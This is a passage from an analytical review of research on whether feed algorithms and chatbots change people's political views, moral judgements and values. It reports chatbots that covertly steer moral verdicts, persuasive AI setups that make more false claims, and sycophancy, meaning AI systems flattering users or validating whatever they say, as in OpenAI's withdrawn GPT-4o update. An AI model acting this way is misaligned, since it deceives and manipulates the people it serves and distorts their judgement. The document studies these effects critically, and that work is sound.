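In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured choices and opinions separately. They built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some participants got two recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just watched and two that took the opposite side, while others got three and one.

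Conservatives who saw slanted recommendations chose a share of liberal videos 12 percentage points smaller than conservatives who saw balanced ones. Among liberals, the slanted recommendations raised that share by 6 points. Picking at random from the slanted recommendations would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so the change in what was offered can account for the whole change in viewing. People's own tastes also affected their choices, since with either set of recommendations, liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

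The recommendations changed people's opinions much less than they changed what people watched. Liu and colleagues scored views on each policy from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no significant effect. In one experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative, and moderates whose first video was conservative 0.05 more conservative. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos, and some were assigned a series of increasingly extreme ones. The researchers found no consistent polarizing effect across the four experiments, which had 8,883 participants in total.

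Moderates' opinions did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative, but raising the share of later recommendations on one side from half to three-quarters had little further effect. The average session lasted 23 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a small group of vulnerable people.

### Tastes and values over years

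These experiments are good evidence that feeds don't quickly convert large numbers of people to new political views. They are much less informative about Tom's cycling, because they mostly measured political attitudes and feelings towards opponents. Gauthier and colleagues provide some rough evidence about taste. They found that X's algorithm raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts in users' feeds by 9 percentage points, but after seven weeks, the share of entertainment accounts among the accounts users followed had not changed significantly. Still, people can enjoy something new without following anyone, and seven weeks is a short time to develop an interest.

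We also can't work out the effect of ten years from the effect of seven weeks. If a shift of 0.12 standard deviations every seven weeks continued, it would reach about 0.9 in a year, enough to make an average person more conservative than about four-fifths of the population. If people adjusted to the new feed and then stopped changing, it would stay at 0.12. The difference that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found between East and West Germans had built up over decades under different systems, and an experiment that moved a few West Germans to the East for seven weeks would probably have missed it.

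Experiments can also miss changes in taste because their participants share a culture with everyone outside the experiment. If musicians write shorter songs because recommendation algorithms favour them, listeners hear shorter songs whichever feed they use and may all come to prefer them. A comparison between two groups of listeners would then show no difference, even though algorithms had changed the taste of both. Stray and colleagues similarly note that a ranking used across a whole platform could change what its most popular users post, an effect their own experiment could not capture.

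### Clicking on what one would rather not see

A feed can also fail to give people what they want without changing their preferences. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

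Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely users were to engage with them, such as by sharing, replying or pausing to read. The tweets it selected expressed more anger and more hostility to political opponents than those in the chronological feed, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. When asked, users did not prefer the political tweets it selected. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement-based feed, so their behaviour and their answers supported different rankings.

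Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, found a similar gap when they compared the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others. They measured the correlation between each user's own ranking of values and the ranking in the posts, where 1 means the rankings match and −1 means they are exactly reversed. The correlation averaged 0.30 for all posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the posts the algorithm promoted from among them. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

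Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked or shared mostly fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to object. X's ranking formula can give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore receive more of them and argue more. They have not tested this explanation experimentally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people.

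Suppose Maria sends an angry reply to a post and, a minute later, tells a researcher that she would rather not see such posts. She wants to answer back, but she also wants a calmer evening. Her preference for a feed without these arguments is a meta-preference if it is a wish not to be drawn to them. She returns to the same view each time after scrolling, so the conflict is among preferences she has now, and the algorithm could serve one of these preferences better without altering any. This holds even if we say that her preferences change for a moment whenever she scrolls, like those of Pettigrew's man, who wants to spend only five minutes online until he logs on.

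Maria's reply may not even be evidence that she wanted to see more, since people also respond to things they would rather not have seen. Her answer to the researcher is imperfect evidence too. Milli and colleagues note that economists have usually trusted behaviour more, partly because what people say they want may not predict what they do. Ranking tweets by users' answers reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but it may also have given people more posts that matched their views.

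People can also use a platform while wishing it did not exist. Suppose a student rates being on an app with her friends at 4, being the only one not on it at 1, and nobody having it at 6. She joins because 4 is more than 1, and she would vote to abolish the app because 6 is more than 4. Her ranking is consistent and may have been the same for years. The app's owners can see that she uses it every day, but her use reflects only her preference for being on the app over being the only one left out.

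Maria's case would count as a preference change if, after months of seeing arguments in her feed, she began to say that she wanted them there. To detect this, researchers would have to ask her about the same posts before and after those months, and compare her answers with those of similar people whose feeds had contained fewer arguments. They would also have to ask why she had changed her mind, since she might have come to enjoy the arguments or decided that somebody ought to answer such posts.

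## Can conversation with AI change moral and political preferences?

A chatbot can write to one person at a time and answer that person's objections, whereas a recommendation algorithm chooses among posts that other people have written. Researchers have tested whether conversations with chatbots change people's views on policies, their judgments of particular wrongs, and the priority they give to values such as achievement or concern for others. The experiments usually find a change immediately after the conversation, but the share that lasts ranges from most of it to almost none.

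### Political attitudes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. In the average condition, the conversation moved them 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

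The researchers gave the models eight strategies. Offering facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing (the method used in the door-to-door conversations in Florida) both did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Much of the change was therefore probably in what people believed about the policies, not in what they ultimately cared about.

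*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with motivated human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them returned for a second study after training against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

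| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. In a separate study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with about 21 pence for the AI.

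These effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after a month. In 2026, the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. When the donors faced a new donation decision roughly four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

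Most of this work concerns policies, but chatbots can also affect choices between candidates. Lin and colleagues published a 2025 *Nature* paper on persuading voters through dialogue with AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that earlier experiments have shifted voters' preferences.

### True reasons and many reasons

If people are persuaded mostly by factual claims, it matters whether those claims are true. In the 2025 experiments, about 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be false.

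Falsehoods may only be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it did not become significantly more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

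Someone who supports a policy after learning true and relevant facts has used her judgement. If she supports it because the AI made forty claims too quickly for her to think of objections, the conversation has partly bypassed her judgement, even if every claim was true. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more, but their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the case, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to the listener, or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. People respond to what the claims say under the first two explanations, but under the third, padding would persuade them nearly as well.

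An experiment could test for this by giving some people ten relevant facts and others ten equally checkable facts with little bearing on the issue. If both lists persuaded equally well, people would be responding more to the number of claims than to their relevance. Researchers could also tell participants afterwards which claims were false. People who had relied on the content should then move back to roughly the view they would have formed from the true claims alone. Giving people time to look things up, or to hear the other side from an equally fluent chatbot, would show whether they keep the new view after scrutinizing it.

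The evidence on whether the AI merely overwhelmed people is indirect. Slowing the AI down made it less persuasive, but also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, so either change could explain the result. Attitudes that people form without much thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effects lasted at least as well, relative to their initial size, as those of the human persuaders. This is weak evidence that the AI did not merely overwhelm people, and the comparison is imprecise because so little of either effect remained.

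### Steering people's verdicts on wrongdoing

A chatbot can also mislead with true considerations by choosing which ones to mention. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, instructed a chatbot to do this without revealing its aim. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved. They then spoke to a chatbot for five minutes, reading its replies on a screen, and rated the same act again.

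For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to move the participant away from their first rating. If the rating was above 5, it raised mitigating points, such as pressure on the wrongdoer or the chance of putting things right. If the rating was below 5, it emphasized foreseeable harm and neglected duties. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. For the other four scenarios, a different chatbot talked about a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenarios again.

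The main analysis used the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions. Where it argued for strictness, their average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings after the harmless chats stayed at about 5.4.

Teng and colleagues report these changes as Cohen's d, which divides a difference by a standard deviation. Their values range from 0.735 for leniency to 1.576 for strictness immediately after the conversation, and from 1.038 to more than 2 at two weeks. Dividing the immediate changes in the published means by the combined standard deviation of the ratings before and after gives smaller effects, about 0.45 and 0.95. The claim that the effects grew is also weakly supported, because the two-week ratings did not differ significantly from those taken immediately after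 the conversation.

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, but people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of 5. The chatbot still had an immediate effect in both directions. By the follow-up, however, control ratings that had started high had fallen without any persuasion, which makes the lasting shift towards leniency harder to attribute to the chatbot.

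Overall, punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, and the difference was gone two weeks later. But when the chatbot had argued for strictness, participants wanted significantly more punishment at the follow-up than at the start. Participants found the persuasive chatbot and the harmless one equally likeable and convincing. This does not support the researchers' inference that participants did not notice the steering, since someone can see that a chatbot is arguing for one side and still like it.

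### Models built on opposed moral theories

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o deontological principles, under which some acts are wrong even when they bring about more good, and another version utilitarian principles, under which acts are judged by their effect on overall well-being. In the first study, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two models, assigned at random, before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas alone once more.

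In half the dilemmas, doing harm would bring about a better result overall, so the two theories disagree. In the other half it would achieve too little to justify it, and both theories reject it. If R₁ is the share of harmful acts a person rejects where the theories disagree, and R₂ the share where they agree, the standard method gives

U = R₂ − R₁ and D = R₁ ÷ (1 − U)

U measures utilitarian inclination and D deontological inclination. A person who rejects nine of the ten harms that achieve little and six of the ten that do more good has U = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and D = 0.6 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.86. The scores are separate because someone who accepts more harm may have come to care more about consequences or less about rules. The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is about the average for the whole study.

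| Model and inclination | Before | After discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological model: deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological model: utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian model: deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian model: utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the inclination it was built to express and left the other roughly unchanged. After two weeks, about 72 per cent of the deontological shift and 81 per cent of the utilitarian shift remained. Only the deontological decline was statistically significant. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer, but groups of 60 and 64 people are too small for the difference between 72 and 81 per cent to be strong evidence of this.

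Participants in this study were randomly assigned to one of the two models, so it can show that the models had different effects. But everyone talked to a chatbot, so we cannot tell how much people would have changed by rethinking the dilemmas alone. A second study, with 274 Americans, added a group that worked through the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the deontological model again increased deontological inclination, and the utilitarian model again increased utilitarian inclination. The second study is better evidence than a study of 53 people, although it had no follow-up.

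The second study also asked people to rate 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, none of which the models were programmed to promote. The deontological model appeared to make people less willing to vote for all 11 by strengthening their deontological inclinations. The list included abortion rights, a ban on most private guns and the torture of terrorists, so the effect looks like a general reluctance to approve anything morally risky rather than a move to the left or right. Agreement with abortion rights fell by an estimated 0.52 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no significant effect through utilitarian inclinations. These estimates assume that the inclinations themselves change people's views of the policies. The researchers randomly assigned the models but could not randomly assign moral inclinations, and people with strong deontological inclinations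 may dislike the policies for other reasons.

### Value priorities after a chat that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied chatbots that had no side to argue, unlike those in the two moral experiments. In their preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, 200 American adults wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Each participant advised on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each.

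Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were instructed to help them think without promoting any value or recommending a decision. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody had AI help with the third dilemma.

The questionnaire sorts values into four groups. Openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power, are personal values. Conservation (CO), such as tradition and security, and self-transcendence (ST), or concern for others, are social ones. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their scores, so that the result shows priorities and not a habit of giving high marks, and then calculated

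personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) ÷ 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) ÷ 10

After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a 1-to-6 scale than in the group that read the fixed text (d = 0.37 to 0.51). Most of the rise came from self-enhancement. People's original ratings for self-transcendence hardly changed, so they had not come to care much less about others.

By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero. The chatbot groups had moved back by 0.20 to 0.27 points, and the control group had drifted slowly towards personal focus throughout, which also narrowed the gap.

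All three chatbots moved people in the same direction, and how much people liked a chatbot did not predict how far they moved. Rahman and colleagues link the direction to earlier findings that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western societies, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The conversations took nearly four minutes longer than reading the text, so the extra time thinking about the dilemma may explain some of the shift.

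### Why a verdict might outlast a change in priorities

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that chatbots can change people's moral verdicts for weeks but their values only for minutes. Teng and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues asked participants again about the cases they had discussed, while Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and a new set of questions. A participant who decided after five minutes' discussion that the manager had behaved badly may just remember that conclusion, or the argument for it. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit the role of memory, but giving people 20 dilemmas they had never seen would be a better check.

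There is also a reason to expect the difference. Rahman and colleagues explain that a person's overall ranking of values changes slowly over years, but the values that come to mind in a particular judgement depend on the situation. An hour spent on career decisions makes achievement seem important, and the feeling weakens once attention moves elsewhere. Someone who has reached a verdict on a case has a definite answer to return to, but her priorities are involved in everything she does, so her work, family and habits will keep moving them back to what they were.

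But changes in values do not always fade so quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise designed to make people care more about others, whose effects were still detectable four weeks later. Like the chatbots in the two moral experiments, the exercise pushed people in a particular direction. How long a change lasts may therefore depend more on whether someone argued for it than on whether it was a change in a verdict or a value. A chatbot that argued for achievement over family for half an hour might have a longer-lasting effect than one that only helped people think, but none of these experiments tested this.

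### Do people discount a chatbot that disagrees with them?

There were good reasons to expect these experiments to fail. Lyu and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", which finds that people distrust and devalue advice from algorithms. The distrust is stronger on moral questions, because people think a machine lacks the human mind that such advice requires. People also resist attempts to change their moral principles when they suspect a hidden motive, though a chatbot may have an advantage here if it seems to have no motives.

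Initial disagreement did little to prevent persuasion in live conversation. In the 2026 political experiments, 48 per cent of participants who began by opposing the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to human persuaders. The 2025 estimate for the most persuasive AI was 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 15.9 among all participants. Part of the difference arises because someone who starts at 20 out of 100 has more room to move up than someone who starts at 80. Hackenburg and colleagues add that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

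These results are compatible with the distrust that earlier studies found. Many of those studies asked people to imagine advice from a machine or showed them a fixed message. People may say they would ignore a chatbot but still be persuaded when it gives them an argument they cannot answer. They may also discount it before the conversation starts. The experiments paid people to talk about politics with a partner who disagreed, whereas people at home can end a conversation if they dislike where it is going.

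### From a shifted rating to a different future

None of these experiments asked people to rank whole futures. The policy ratings come closest, but they also depend on beliefs about what each policy would do. Suppose a chatbot convinces our farmer that the city would bring better hospitals to the valley, and she votes for it. To test whether what she wants has changed, researchers would have to describe both futures to her in full, including the hospitals, and see whether she ranked them differently months after the conversation. A lower rating for the manager's favouritism is even weaker evidence about the society she would choose, because the chatbot may only have led her to imagine a more sympathetic manager.

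The effect of a single conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of years of use. Suppose each conversation moves an attitude by 10 points, and 40 per cent of the accumulated change remains after each month, roughly as in the 2025 follow-up. One conversation leaves 4 points after a month and 1.6 after two. With one such conversation every month, the total change approaches 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points just after each conversation and 6.7 just before the next. But the decay probably slows down, and a small part of each change may last. In the 2026 follow-up, which used other models and issues, about a seventh of the effect remained after a median of ten months, whereas a constant decay of 60 per cent a month would have left practically nothing.

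The calculation assumes that every conversation has as much effect as the first, although people's views may reach a limit or people may grow used to the arguments. It also assumes that the chatbot always argues for the same position. A chatbot that mostly agreed with its users would push people with different opinions in different directions.

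## Does AI sycophancy change preferences or harden the ones people have?

If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, it will probably say yes, and it will probably also say yes if she asks whether they are getting shorter. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses this example to introduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly argued for positions that researchers had chosen. A sycophantic chatbot takes its position from the user, so it may leave her preferences as they are and make them harder to change.

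### How approval rewards agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gave an early explanation of sycophancy. It found that, other things being equal, people preferred chatbot replies that matched the user's beliefs. The researchers took pairs of replies for which people had recorded a preference. They described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from them. The model was right about 71.3 per cent of the pairs it had not seen, nearly as good as a far larger preference model trained on the same data.

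Even a slight preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect. Suppose two replies are equally accurate and clear, but one agrees with the user, and raters choose it 55 times out of 100. A model that learns to predict their choices will score the agreeing reply slightly higher. A chatbot trained only to maximise that score should then agree every time, rather than 55 per cent of the time.

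Later studies attribute less of chatbots' sycophancy to human approval. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data, including the one Anthropic used. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compares preference data with the example answers that chatbots learn to imitate at an earlier stage of training. The preference data were more sycophantic for only one model, OLMo 3. Some of a chatbot's agreeableness may therefore come from copying agreeable examples.

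### OpenAI's withdrawn update

OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT in April 2025 because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

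OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked helpful alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the ratings came from users rather than paid raters, training directly rewarded the model for pleasing the people it was advising.

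A small number of users tried OpenAI's update before its release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. Its account gives no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI promised in its first statement on the affair, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with users who enjoy flattery at first and tire of it later, much as readers come to distrust a site full of clickbait. It would not help with a user who ends up satisfied because the chatbot has changed his preferences, which is how the final-reward objective fails.

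### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, measured how often 11 language models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They used three sets of material:

- 3,027 general requests for advice, each with a human answer. The models endorsed the user 48 per cent "more" than people did.
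- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of which other members had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47 per cent.

Cheng and colleagues report that AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. News reports interpret this figure differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* says a chatbot is 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view, which is a relative increase. The Decoder gives the differences on the advice requests in percentage points.

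The 49 in the claim is a difference in percentage points. It appears to be the average of three results, (48 + 51 + 47) ÷ 3 ≈ 48.7. The 48 comes from advice requests, for which a table in the preprint by Cheng and colleagues (2025) puts the human rate at 39.1 per cent and the models' rates between 77.2 and 94.3 per cent, with an average of about 87.4 per cent. In relative terms, the models endorsed users more than twice as often on these requests (87.4 ÷ 39.1 ≈ 2.2). The 49 can't be a relative increase, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was 0 and a percentage increase can't be calculated from 0.

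The human rate was 0 only because the researchers picked posts that people had condemned, and a new group of readers would probably have defended some of the posters. Cheng and colleagues say their results hold when they use crowdworkers' judgements instead. The rates for advice also leave out replies that did not clearly endorse or reject the user's action, which made up more than half of each model's replies and 69 per cent of the human ones. If we count all replies, people explicitly endorsed the user about 12 per cent of the time and GPT-5 about 39 per cent. By that measure, two of the 11 models endorsed users less often than people did.

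### Being right and making up

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

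The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the reply or chatbot took their side. "Repair" combines apologising, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
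| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the dispute. Of those the AI had criticised, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had supported. This may be partly because the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

Participants still rated supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the first and third experiments were 13 per cent more willing to return to it with similar questions. They trusted replies labelled as AI less than those labelled as human, but both affected their judgement of the dispute equally.

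These experiments cannot show how much of the gap came from the agreement itself. Suppose people who talk to the supportive chatbot rate themselves 5 and those who talk to the critical one rate themselves 4. Both groups may have started at 4, and the supportive chatbot raised one group's rating, or both may have started at 5, and the critical chatbot lowered the other's. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The critical chatbot didn't give honest assessments either, because it treated every participant as wrong before hearing the story, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen conflicts in which either side might have a point.

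### Stronger opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. Brief conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeing one made them less so. The agreeing chatbot also made people more likely to think they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. The paper had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost reported on it.

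Participants chose the agreeing chatbots when they could, and saw them as unbiased but the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Mistaking an agreeing chatbot for an impartial one can make someone much too confident, even if she reasons well. Suppose she thinks a hunch is as likely to be true as false. She believes the chatbot affirms 90 per cent of true hunches and 30 per cent of false ones, so each affirmation triples the odds in the hunch's favour. If she treats each reply as separate evidence, three affirmations raise the odds from even to 27 to 1, and she becomes 96 per cent confident. But if the chatbot really affirms 90 per cent of all hunches, true or false, its agreement is no evidence that the hunch is true. United Nations University describes a more formal model in which even an ideal reasoner can be drawn into a spiral of growing confidence, offering a bolder version of the idea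 each time the AI approves of the last.

Much of this concerns beliefs. Rathje and colleagues attribute the more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts. Someone may support a policy more strongly because she has heard only its advantages, even though she cares about the same things as before. Similarly, a participant in Cheng's live chats may value a friendship as much as ever but now be convinced that the friend overreacted. Neither set of experiments shows that sycophancy changes what people ultimately care about.

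### Value judgements in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for deeper effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit those values. It defines values as guiding principles that apply across many situations, not passing preferences.

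The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is only degraded scrubland, which would distort his beliefs. It might instead pressure him, without his noticing, into believing that economic needs should come before the environment, which would distort his value judgement. Or he might keep his own view but let the AI write a public comment that misrepresents it.

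A single conversation seldom reveals someone's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for such distortion. For value judgements, they looked for users leaving moral questions to Claude. In some conversations, Claude called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship, without helping them work out what mattered to them.

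Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, the most common kind of severe case, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements was rarer. The rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 cases a day on a service that handled 100 million conversations a day.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Such conversations became more common in this feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but users may have come to trust Claude more, or different users may have chosen to give feedback.

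A thumbs-up records what a user thinks at the time. Some people who sent messages that Claude had written for them regretted it afterwards, saying things like "it wasn't me". Their regret suggests that they had acted against values they already held. But high ratings may also come from people who want someone else to decide for them. Sharma and colleagues accept this possibility and don't regard deference as harmful in itself. It is hard to tell from a transcript whether a user gave up her own judgement or heard a good argument and changed her mind.

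### A preference that never has to change

Suppose Leo has quarrelled with his brother over a loan. He wants to hear that he was right, to hold out for an apology, and to be a fair person. A chatbot that takes his side satisfies the first preference and strengthens the second. It also makes him less likely to notice that holding out for an apology conflicts with being fair.

Strengthening a preference someone already has can reverse their choice and so change their future. If Leo rates holding out at 4 and making peace at 6, he will make peace. If a week of agreement from the chatbot raises holding out to 7, he will hold out instead, even though he cares as much about his brother as before.

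The chatbot can also affect Leo's choice by preventing a change in his preferences. Suppose he at first wants to hold out. Without the chatbot, he would have complained to his wife, who would have pointed out that his brother had just lost his job, and within a month Leo would have wanted to apologise. With the chatbot, he still wants to hold out. Carroll and colleagues count a system as influencing someone if his preferences develop differently than they would have without it, so by their definition the chatbot has influenced Leo. A researcher who only compared his preferences before and after that month would find no change and might conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

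Asking Leo later won't settle whether the change was harmful, because he may be glad of whatever he did. A better reason to object is that the chatbot's version of events left out a relevant fact that his wife's included. Leo already wants to be fair, so he has his own reason to prefer the judgement he would make after hearing that fact.

Larger changes in values may depend on the same kind of discomfort. The woman who joined the sugar boycott in the 1790s began by feeling uneasy about her tea. If something had reassured her each time that she was a good person and the plantations were not her concern, she might have kept her old values and been content with them. Callard's music student likewise makes progress only because she suspects that her present tastes are deficient. Sycophancy can remove this suspicion without arguing against the new value. The people who would have objected are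 also absent, since usually only one side of a quarrel is talking to the chatbot.

Resistance to change can also protect people. Someone whose friends are drawing her into a cult may be better off with a chatbot that reinforces her doubts. So whether hardening a preference is harmful depends partly on what would otherwise have changed it.

### When people need agreement

People often ask for support because they need it. A woman whose partner shouts at her every night may ask whether it is unreasonable to want to leave. If her account is accurate, a chatbot that tells her she has good reason to leave is both agreeing with her and giving good advice. A chatbot that always looked for fault on both sides would serve her badly. A sycophantic chatbot would also serve her badly if she had started by saying that the shouting was her own fault, because it might agree with that too.

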